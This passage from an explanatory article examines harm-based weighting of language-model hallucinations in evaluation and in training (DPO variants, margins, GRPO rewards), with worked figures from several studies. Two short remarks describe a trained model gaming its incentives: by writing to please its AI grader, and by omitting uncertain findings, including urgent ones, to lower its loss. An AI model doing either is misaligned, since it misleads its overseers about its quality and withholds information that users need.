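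The letters also only rank harms by severity. To turn them into weights, an evaluator needs a quantity such as lost time in good health. If a temporary injury takes one month of good health from a patient and a death takes 20 years, the death is 240 times as bad. By comparison, the published weights for the most severe errors are usually only 5 to 25 times those for minor ones.

Court records show how much money some errors cost. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia awarded a passenger about C$650 in damages because the airline's chatbot had given false information about bereavement fares. Such records don't show how many invented citations lawyers caught before filing, and a lawyer's penalty doesn't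 measure the harm to the client.

Where no records exist, an evaluator can ask people to make trade-offs. In swing weighting, a method from decision analysis, people imagine the worst outcome on every measure and say which one they would most like to swing to its best level. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 10 wrong doses, 50 invented citations and 200 wrong dates. A respondent who could eliminate only one group chooses the doses and gives that improvement 100 points. By comparison, the respondent gives 40 points to eliminating the citations and 20 to eliminating the dates. Dividing each score by the number of errors in its group gives 10 points per wrong dose, 0.8 per invented citation and 0.1 per wrong date, a ratio of 100 : 8 : 1.

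The question needs to state how many errors of each kind are being compared. Someone asked only whether doses are "more important" than dates might answer "five times", which could mean five times per error or in total. The evaluator can test the answer by asking whether the respondent would accept 100 more wrong dates to avoid one wrong dose. The evaluator also needs to say whether the errors have already misled someone. If respondents allow for the chance that a reader catches the error, multiplying their weights by $r_i$ counts that chance twice.

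Lei and colleagues use a simpler task called best-worst scaling. They showed language models four questions at a time and asked them to pick the one where a failure would have the greatest consequences and the one where it would have the least. They used a statistical model to turn these choices into a score for each of 15,000 questions, then converted the scores into costs. On 1,500 of the questions, the models' ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with a ranking based on the choices of 25 people.

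Choices like these show which errors are more harmful more reliably than they show how much more harmful they are. If every judge considers a fatal dose worse than a wrong tax deadline, and the deadline worse than the wrong release date for a film, their choices will be unanimous in both comparisons, even though the first difference in harm is far larger. The estimated size of each harm therefore depends heavily on how the researchers convert scores into amounts of harm, and a correlation between rankings can't test that conversion.

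Their main result doesn't depend much on unequal penalties either. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 62%, yet Gemini had the higher overall score, 0.823 to 0.730. Half the benchmark consists of questions that a model should refuse, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 38% of those, compared with 8% for Gemini. If every error carried the same penalty, Gemini would still have the higher average utility whenever that penalty exceeded about 0.66 points. The reversal shows that penalizing wrong answers matters, but not that the penalties need to differ.

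### Objections and replies

Harm depends on who reads the text and what they do with it, so no set of weights can be right for everyone. A pharmacist may notice a wrong dose in a reference tool, while a parent at home may give it to a child. Users can also come to rely on a model more over time if it makes so few errors that they stop checking. Evaluators can set weights for each deployment and measure reliance again when the users or the model change. The problem is more serious for public leaderboards, because their operators don't know how readers will use the models. The operators can publish the error counts and let readers choose the weights.

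Another difficulty is that severity labels only rank errors, as FACET's grades did. Sometimes the order is enough. Suppose model A makes 1 critical, 6 major and 20 minor errors, and model B makes 4, 4 and 20:

| Errors at least this severe | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | 4 |
| Major | 7 | 8 |
| Minor | 27 | 28 |

A makes more major errors than B, but it has fewer errors at or above every level. It therefore gets the lower penalty with any positive weights that rise with severity. If the weights for minor, major and critical errors are $w_1 < w_2 < w_3$, and $N_j$ is the number of errors at level $j$ or above, the weighted sum equals

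$$w_1 N_1 + (w_2 - w_1) N_2 + (w_3 - w_2) N_3$$

and every term is smaller for A.

When the order isn't enough, ranges are more honest than single numbers. Suppose model A makes 4 wrong doses, 20 invented citations and 100 wrong dates, while model B makes 8, 10 and 60. With the original weights of 30, 6 and 0.8, A's penalty is 320 and B's is 348. Now suppose the weight of a dose is uncertain. A does better as long as

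$$4w_{\text{dose}} > 10w_{\text{citation}} + 40w_{\text{date}}, \quad \text{or} \quad w_{\text{dose}} > 23$$

With a damage of 50, A is the better choice only if readers rely on wrong doses more than 46% of the time. The evaluator therefore needs to measure how often they do. A is better if readers miss errors as often as the physicians who reviewed patient messages and nobody catches the errors later, but B is better if readers miss only one in eight.

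Adding up weights also assumes that harms add up, which they often don't. If a text doubles the dose and halves the time between doses, a patient who follows it takes four times the intended amount, which may do far more harm than the sum of what each error would do alone. Conversely, three invented citations for one claim mislead the reader about only one thing, and a reader who catches the first will probably check the others. One solution is to group errors by the decision they affect, judge the combined harm to each decision, and add up only across decisions. This takes more work than multiplying counts by weights, so it makes most sense for texts that lead directly to action.

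Rare disasters can account for most of the expected harm. If one wrong dose in 10,000 kills someone and the evaluator counts a death as 1,000,000 points, those deaths add 100 points to the average harm of a wrong dose, over three times the 30 points in the original example. A test that turns up 1,000 wrong doses has a 90% chance of containing no fatal one, so it will usually miss the largest part of the harm. If it contains one, it will overestimate that part as 1,000 points instead of 100. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors in summaries of 100 emergency visits had low potential for harm on average, but 100 visits are too few to rule out a rare fatal error.

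An evaluator can get some protection from a hard limit by rejecting any model whose rate of grave errors exceeds it, then comparing the rest by expected harm. As with worst-error scoring, a model can't make up for grave errors by avoiding small ones. The limit also removes the need to assign a numerical harm to a death, but the test must still be large. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 responses contain a grave error, an evaluator needs about 3,000 responses with no grave errors.

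People also disagree about whose harm counts. In the comparison of models A and B, patients might put the damage from a wrong dose at 50 points and the hospital's insurer at 30. If readers rely on 60% of wrong doses, the weights are 30 and 18, so the patients should prefer A and the insurer B. Averaging the two weights gives 24, just enough to favour A, but it would hide the disagreement and leave the outcome to whoever decided how much each side's view should count. If the evaluator publishes both weights and the reliance and damage figures behind them, each side can see that they disagree about the damage, not about how often readers rely on a wrong dose.

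## How are unequal weights built into training, and what do they change?

Developers can use harm-based weights in training as well as in scoring, so that a model learns to avoid wrong doses more strongly than wrong dates. Unlike scoring a finished text, training changes what the model writes, in whatever way lowers its loss. The model may make fewer grave errors, but it may also say less or make more of the low-weighted errors.

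Much of the direct evidence comes from vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them. Most of the models in these studies are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so the results are a better guide to how weighted losses work than to how today's leading models would respond to them.

### How a model learns from pairs of answers

A preference loss uses pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$: a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. For hallucination, the rejected answer typically contains an invented detail and the chosen one is a corrected version. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen answer:

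$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

The loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. The loss falls as $\Delta$ rises, so training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

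A pair's influence on the model depends on the slope of the loss, which has size $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. At the start, the two copies are identical, so $\Delta$ is 0 and the size is 0.05. It falls to 0.01 when $\Delta$ reaches 22. DPO therefore concentrates on pairs that the model hasn't learned yet, but it gives the same weight to an invented pedestrian as to a wrong shirt colour.

### Weighting the rejected answer

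The best-known attempt to change this is HSA-DPO, a severity-aware version of DPO from Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*. GPT-4 and GPT-4V first graded errors in image descriptions and answers, sentence by sentence, as minor (1 point), moderate (2) or major (3). The researchers trained a smaller model to do the same grading. For each flawed answer, this detector listed the errors and another model rewrote the answer without them, which produced a rejected and a chosen version. The loss multiplies the rejected answer's part of $\Delta$ by a severity $S$:

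$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HSA}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - S\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

$S$ is the average severity of all the sentences in the rejected answer, with correct sentences counted as 0. A six-sentence description with one major error (3 points) therefore has $S = 3/6 = 0.5$. Standard DPO corresponds to $S = 1$, so the weighted loss initially pushes this answer down half as hard as standard DPO, even though the error has the highest grade. The weighted loss penalizes an answer more heavily than standard DPO only if the answer's sentences average more than one point each.

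The weight $S$ also applies to correct text, so changing it affects how training treats accurate sentences as well as how strongly it discourages the error. Suppose both answers open with the same two accurate sentences, and training has changed the log-probability of that opening by $u$. In standard DPO the opening cancels out, because $u - u = 0$. In HSA-DPO it contributes $(1 - S)u$. If $S = 2$, the loss falls when the accurate opening becomes less likely, and if $S = 0.5$, it falls when the opening becomes more likely.

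Xiao and colleagues trained two models with and without the severity weight. Object HalBench and AMBER are tests in which a model describes images. Coverage is the share of an image's objects that the description mentions.

| Model and measure | Before training | Standard DPO | HSA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5: responses with an invented object (Object HalBench) | 46.3% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5: responses with a hallucination (AMBER) | 36.4% | 15.5% | 13.4% |
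| LLaVA-1.5: coverage (AMBER) | 51.0% | 47.8% | 47.3% |
| Qwen-VL: responses with an invented object (Object HalBench) | 36.0% | 14.3% | 11.0% |
| Qwen-VL: responses with a hallucination (AMBER) | 31.0% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
| Qwen-VL: coverage (AMBER) | 53.2% | 53.2% | 52.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from preference training itself. The Object HalBench percentages are consistent with a test of 300 responses. If that was the test's size, the severity weight reduced the number of flawed responses from 20 to 16 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 43 to 33 for Qwen-VL. Chance could explain either difference, although every hallucination measure on these two tests moved in the same direction for both models. By comparison, when the researchers had the rewriting model correct answers without the detector's list of errors, 42.1% of LLaVA-1.5's responses still contained an invented object.

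The experiment also does not show that grading severity caused the gain. Replacing $S$ with any constant other than 1 would also have changed the balance between raising the chosen answer's probability and lowering the rejected one's. Training with the same constant for every pair would have separated the two explanations.

### Requiring a larger margin

A second option leaves $\Delta$ alone but requires it to be larger when the rejected answer is worse. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, compared this approach with standard DPO and HSA-DPO. Their margin loss is

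$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\beta(\Delta - m)), \qquad m = \lambda \cdot \frac{S}{3}$$

with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. A minor error requires a margin of about 0.17 and a major one a margin of 0.5.

They started from 8,386 of the answer pairs released with HSA-DPO and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in four ways. Two runs used all the pairs, one with standard DPO and one with HSA-DPO. For the two margin runs, a pair stayed in the data if either of two AI judges approved it. The model tried to repair the chosen answers in rejected pairs, and a third judge checked the repairs. In one margin run the judges got only written instructions ("zero-shot"), which left 8,062 pairs. In the other they also saw two examples ("two-shot"), which left 7,874.

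| Training | Responses with an invented object (Object HalBench) | Responses with a hallucination (AMBER) | Coverage (AMBER) | F1 on yes-or-no questions (POPE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.00% | 35.90% | 51.70% | 84.18 |
| Standard DPO | 37.67% | 25.20% | 49.90% | 83.88 |
| HSA-DPO | 38.00% | 25.10% | 50.00% | 83.91 |
| Margin, zero-shot judges | 36.00% | 25.50% | 49.60% | 83.87 |
| Margin, two-shot judges | 40.33% | 26.90% | 50.40% | Not available |

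POPE tests whether a model can tell if a particular object is in an image. All four trained models hallucinated less in descriptions than the original model, but the three with valid POPE results did slightly worse than it on that test. Severity weighting had no consistent advantage. Assuming Object HalBench again contained 300 responses, HSA-DPO had one more flawed response than standard DPO, and the better margin run had five fewer. Each trained model's percentage has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so these differences are too small to rank the methods.

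The two margin runs used the same loss but differed by 4.33 points, a larger gap than the one between either run and standard DPO. The choice of training pairs, or chance variation between runs, therefore mattered at least as much as the loss. Alqahtani and colleagues acknowledge that their judged runs changed both the data and the loss, so we can't tell from the results which was responsible. The wider set-up mattered even more. Xiao and colleagues reported that about 8,000 pairs were enough to bring LLaVA-1.5 below 13.6% on Object HalBench.

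The margin could hardly have made a large difference. With it, the pull of a pair is $\beta\sigma(-\beta(\Delta - m))$. At the start of training, the largest margin raises $\sigma$ from 0.5 to $\sigma(0.05) = 0.512$, an increase of 2.5%. Later in training, the increase at any given $\Delta$ can approach but never exceed

$$e^{\beta m} - 1 = e^{0.05} - 1 \approx 5.1\%$$

The experiment tested a very small difference in weight. A major error counted at most 3.4% more than a minor one in training, whereas published evaluation weights usually make a major error count several times as much.

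They average severity, $S$, over the errors in the rejected answer, so adding a minor error can lower it. An answer with one major error has $S = 3$ and a margin of 0.5. If it also gets a minor detail wrong, $S$ falls to 2 and the margin to 0.33. This breaks the rule that adding an error should never improve a score. Averaging over sentences instead can also break the rule, because adding a sentence with a minor error lowers any average above 1.

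Larger margins can have much stronger effects, at least on paper. The figures below are for $\beta = 0.1$ and compare the pull of a pair with and without the margin:

| Margin | At the start of training | Upper limit later in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.05 times |
| 5 | 1.24 times | 1.6 times |
| 20 | 1.76 times | 7.4 times |
| 100 | 2.00 times | About 22,000 times |

A margin can at most double a pair's influence on training at the start, so an evaluator who wants a grave error to count 25 times as much as a minor one can't get that ratio from a margin at that stage. A large margin mainly keeps training the model on pairs that standard DPO would treat as learned.

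Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, used a method called F-DPO, which applies a margin of 100 if the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one isn't, and no margin otherwise. If the original data mark a false answer as preferred over a factual one, F-DPO first swaps the two. The researchers compared two versions on five models. Both swapped such pairs, but only one added the margin. The first two columns of results below show how often an AI judge found noticeable factual errors in responses on the researchers' own test. The last two cover AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 prompts.

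| Model | Own test, swapping only | Own test, swapping and margin | AlpacaEval, before training | AlpacaEval, after F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 17.6% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.4% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

The margin greatly reduced errors on the researchers' own test for four of the five models. On AlpacaEval the changes were small, and Qwen3-8B, which had improved most in absolute terms on the first test, made more errors than before training. GPT-4o-mini labelled the training data and also graded the responses, so some of the improvement may come from the models learning to write answers that it grades highly. Its grades agreed well with people's on a sample (a correlation of 0.8), but both can favour cautious answers.

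These results show that a large margin can matter, but not that different errors need different margins. Chaduvula and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to put invented names, unverifiable statements, vague reasoning and missing critical facts in the same category, so contradictions, unsupported claims and omissions all received the same penalty.

### Weighting the whole comparison

The simplest way to make a pair count three times as much is to multiply its loss by three. Its gradient is then exactly three times as large as that of an unweighted pair at the same $\Delta$. The actual ratio between the pairs' gradients narrows during training, because the model learns the heavily weighted pairs sooner and their gradients shrink.

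Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, used weights from 1 to 3 in this way, but based them on the contrast between the two answers rather than on harm. A pair got a weight of 1 if the answers were near paraphrases, 2 if both accepted a false assumption in the question but one gave better detail, and 3 if only the rejected answer accepted the assumption. For example, a question about the colour of someone's high heels assumes that the person is wearing them.

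| Accuracy (%) | LLaVA-1.5: before | Equal weights | Weights of 1 to 3 | Qwen2-VL: before | Equal weights | Weights of 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises an object that is present | 94.9 | 87.4 | 84.3 | 93.3 | 93.4 | 92.0 |
| Rejects a plausible object that is absent | 58.5 | 76.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Rejects a question's false assumption | 5.9 | 83.5 | 84.7 | 58.0 | 80.4 | 82.8 |
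| Answers a question whose assumption is true | 100.0 | 75.5 | 72.4 | 88.0 | 75.3 | 69.6 |

Training made both models much better at noticing false assumptions, but also more likely to get questions with true assumptions wrong. Adding the weights increased both effects. On questions about whether an object is present, weighting made LLaVA-1.5 correctly deny 4.8 more of every 100 plausible but absent objects, and wrongly deny 3.1 more of every 100 present ones. With equal numbers of questions about absent and present objects, the weighted model is better if wrongly accepting an absent object is more than 0.64 times as bad as wrongly denying a present one.

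Someone checking a photograph for hazards might reject that trade, since missing a hazard could be much worse than a false alarm. Khayatan and colleagues used the weights of 1 to 3 to concentrate training on clear examples, not to reflect which error is worse. The change in the balance between false alarms and missed objects was a side effect.

### Weighting single passages

The three methods above attach one weight to a whole answer or pair, although an error may occupy a single line. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, tried weighting individual lines. Their model wrote reports on chest X-rays and often compared the image with an earlier exam it had not been given. These comparisons can mislead and can also replace useful information. For example, a reader can't tell from "cardiac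 size is unchanged" whether the heart is enlarged.

GPT-4 edited 19,806 real reports to remove references to earlier exams. The edited report became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. In the formula for $\Delta$, the researchers replaced the log-probability of each report with a weighted sum over its lines $y_1, \dots, y_n$:

$$f(\pi, y, x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

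The weight $v_i$ is 1 if the line refers to an earlier exam or is the edited version of such a line, and $\gamma$ otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$ this is standard DPO, and with $\gamma = 0$ only the differences between the two reports count. A severity grade could replace $v_i$, which would apply the penalty to the error and not to accurate lines.

| Training | Lines about earlier exams per report (1,383 cases) | RadGraph-F1 (higher is better) | Reports with a major error (33 cases) |
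|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 0.201 | 21 |
| $\gamma = 1$ | 0.42 | 0.194 | 21 |
| $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.28 | 0.175 | 28 |
| $\gamma = 0$ | 0.39 | 0.197 | 23 |

Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 removed the most references to earlier exams, but a radiologist or trainee found major errors in 28 of the model's 33 reports, compared with 21 of 33 before training. Training had reduced the error that the loss targeted but made the rest of the report worse. The sample of 33 is small, but RadGraph-F1, which compares the findings in a report with those in the original, also fell significantly across all 1,383 cases.

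The weighting itself probably did not cause the extra errors, because $\gamma = 0$, which concentrates completely on the targeted lines, did better than $\gamma = 0.5$. The study ran each setting only once, so the extra errors may be specific to that run. The study did show that the preference loss was necessary, since ordinary training on the edited reports left 1.28 references per report.

### Setting prices in reinforcement learning

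In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training and receives a reward for each. The reward can include a separate penalty for each type of error. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) describes an early example, Fine-Grained RLHF, which used three rewards. One covered irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, another factual errors, and the third missing information. The first two applied to parts of an answer and the third to the whole answer. Researchers could trade these qualities against one another by adjusting the weights. For example, a heavier penalty for irrelevance produced shorter and less complete answers.

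Ramos and colleagues (2024) did something similar for translation, using MQM-style severities. An automatic judge marked the words containing each error and graded its severity, and the grade determined the reward for those words. This gives the model more precise information than a single score for the sentence, but the rewards are only as reliable as the judge's grades.

*TruthRL* (2025) scores whole answers to factual questions, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It reported fewer hallucinations with this reward than with one that only distinguished correct answers from all others. These values imply that a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. Changing the −1 to −9 should in principle raise that threshold to 90%.

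How that change affects training depends on the algorithm. *TruthRL* uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. If answer $j$ has reward $R_j$, its advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \bar{R}}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $\text{sd}(R)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

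If a group contains four correct answers and four wrong ones, the correct answers have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1, whether a wrong answer costs 1 point or 1,000. The division by the standard deviation cancels the price. The price matters only when the group contains a third outcome. Suppose a group has two correct answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of abstaining | Advantage of a wrong answer |
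|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| 9 | 1.10 | 0.89 | −1.00 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 9 hardly changes how strongly training discourages wrong answers. It mostly makes training reinforce abstaining almost as strongly as answering correctly. If the model never abstains on a question, the larger penalty has no effect there, because no group contains an abstention. These conclusions come from the formula rather than from experiments, and versions of the algorithm that don't divide by the standard deviation behave differently.

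For long answers, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) combines a reward for factual precision with rewards for detail and relevance, so that a model doesn't gain by saying little. It reports fewer hallucinations together with more detailed answers. A simple reward of this kind is

$$R = \frac{s}{L} + \lambda\log(1 + s)$$

where $s$ is the number of supported claims and $L$ the total number of claims. Suppose a model could make six claims, and is 95%, 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% sure of them. Using the expected value of $s$ as an approximation, the best number of claims is:

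| Reward for detail ($\lambda$) | Best number of claims | Confidence in the last claim included |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 60% |

The model should make only its safest claim if there is no reward for detail, but with a large reward it should include claims that are only slightly more likely to be true than false. The formula ignores what the claims are about, so a claim about a maximum dose scores the same as one about a tablet's colour if the model is 60% confident in each.

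### Which effects have researchers measured?

Lost coverage is the best-documented side effect. Xiao and colleagues found that standard DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5's coverage by 3.2 points, and adding the severity weight lowered it by another 0.5. Coverage also fell in all four of Alqahtani and colleagues' runs, by between 1.3 and 2.1 points. On POPE, their trained models were right slightly more often when they said an object was present (precision rose from 89.9% to between 90.3% and 90.7%), but they missed more of the objects that were there (recall fell from 79.1% to between 78.1% and 78.3%). This pattern is consistent with greater caution, though the researchers point out that average scores can't establish the cause.

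These losses also appear with equal weights, so they come mostly from penalising hallucination at any weight. A heavier weight may make them worse, as Khayatan and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5 suggest, but few experiments have varied only the weight.

The evidence on length is mixed. Chaduvula and colleagues found that their model's answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, overlapped less with the reference answers, and they attribute this to more cautious and concise writing. But overlap scores don't measure caution, and a differently worded answer of the same length would also lower them. Khayatan and colleagues noticed that one way of generating pairs of descriptions could bias a model towards very short or very long ones, so they changed the method to give the chosen and rejected descriptions similar lengths. Without such a precaution, a heavy weight could amplify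 a difference in length unrelated to the error.

Severity weights are meant to reduce grave errors more than small ones, but it is harder to establish whether they do. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4V grade the severity of their models' errors from 0 to 3. The average was 0.65 with standard DPO and 0.60 with HSA-DPO, a fall of 8%. The share of AMBER responses with a hallucination fell by 14% between the same two methods. If the weight had mainly removed grave errors, average severity should have fallen by more than the share of flawed responses.

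The two measures don't cover the same errors, though. If only 13.4% of responses were flawed, the average severity could be at most $0.134 \times 3 = 0.40$. GPT-4V must therefore have found errors that AMBER's measure missed, or graded different responses. A count of minor, moderate and major errors before and after training would answer the question more directly.

A shift towards lightly penalised errors is still mostly a prediction. The radiology reports with more major errors are consistent with it, but they come from a single run in which the other settings didn't show the same pattern. The argument is strongest for omissions, because if a loss penalises invented findings and ignores missing ones, a model can lower its loss by leaving out any finding it is unsure of, including urgent ones.

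### Why good evaluation weights can be poor training weights

A weighted score counts the errors that a model actually makes. In a fixed set of training pairs, researchers choose how often each error appears. Chaduvula and colleagues, for example, generated false answers deliberately and balanced their data so that 44% of pairs contrasted a factual answer with a hallucinated one. If error type $i$ does harm $w_i$, makes up a share $q_i$ of the errors in real use and a share $d_i$ of the training pairs, a pair of that type should get a weight proportional to

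$$\frac{w_i q_i}{d_i}$$

assuming that each pair is equally effective at preventing its own type of error. In the earlier example, a wrong dose had a weight of 30 and a wrong date a weight of 0.8. Suppose the model gets 100 dates wrong for every wrong dose, and the training data contain equal numbers of both. The training weights should then be in the ratio $30 \times 1$ to $0.8 \times 100$, or 30 to 80. Each pair about a date should count 2.7 times as much as a pair about a dose, even though a wrong dose does 37.5 times as much harm.

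Reinforcement learning does not need this correction if the training prompts resemble real ones, because the model's own answers then contain errors at their natural rates. But this leaves few examples of rare errors. An error that occurs once in 10,000 answers will appear about ten times in 100,000, and a very heavy weight would make training depend on those ten answers. Fixed data can also contain too few examples for a weight to help. Xiao and colleagues found little improvement in errors about actions and relationships between objects, and suggest that this was partly because their pairs contained few such errors.

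The assumption that all pairs are equally useful for training is also doubtful. Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SeaPO*, had a language model insert errors into good answers and used the results as bad examples. They varied how much of each answer was wrong, from a few errors ("minor") to almost everything ("critical"), and trained Qwen2.5-7B on each version with KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each answer.

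| Errors in the bad examples | Average over seven scores | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 64.3 | 42.4 |
| Minor | 66.4 | 49.8 |
| Moderate | 67.4 | 52.3 |
| Major | 68.5 | 55.6 |
| Critical | 64.4 | 45.7 |

Bad examples became more useful as their errors increased, but nearly all the benefit disappeared once almost everything in them was wrong. One explanation is that the model already avoids such answers, so it has little to learn from them. The result shows that a scheme that always gives the most weight to the worst answers can spend much of its training on answers the model would never write. It doesn't show that harmful errors make poor training examples, because severity here means the amount of error, not the harm, and a wrong dose can be both dangerous and hard to spot.

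Rao and colleagues also compared types of inserted error. Invented information raised TruthfulQA accuracy to 60.8, flawed logic to 59.5 and incorrect facts to 57.8. A mixture of logical and factual errors reached only 52.6, lower than either type alone. On a set of school mathematics problems, however, the same mixture scored 79.8, at least eight points higher than either type alone. With only one run for each setting, it is hard to tell real interactions between error types from chance, and differences of this size don't justify setting weights by type.

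Mistaken labels also do more damage in training than in evaluation. Wrongly flagging a true claim during evaluation makes one score slightly too low, but the same mistake in training data teaches the model to leave out that claim and perhaps others like it. Xiao and colleagues' detector distinguished hallucinated from accurate segments 87% of the time on their own test, but was only 74% accurate when it also had to name the type of error. Weights based on error type would therefore rely on less accurate labels than the same penalty for every hallucination.

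The effect of a heavy weight in training also depends on settings that evaluation doesn't have. Multiplying every weight in an evaluation score by ten changes no ranking. Multiplying every margin in the study by Alqahtani and colleagues by ten would have raised the largest possible increase in a pair's pull from 5% to 65%. The same change to every reward in GRPO would have no effect, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which would also grow tenfold. A developer who wants wrong doses to count 37.5 times as much as wrong dates therefore can't just copy that number into the loss. The developer has to work out how much pull the number produces, train the model, and then count the wrong doses, the wrong dates and the doses that the model no longer mentions.
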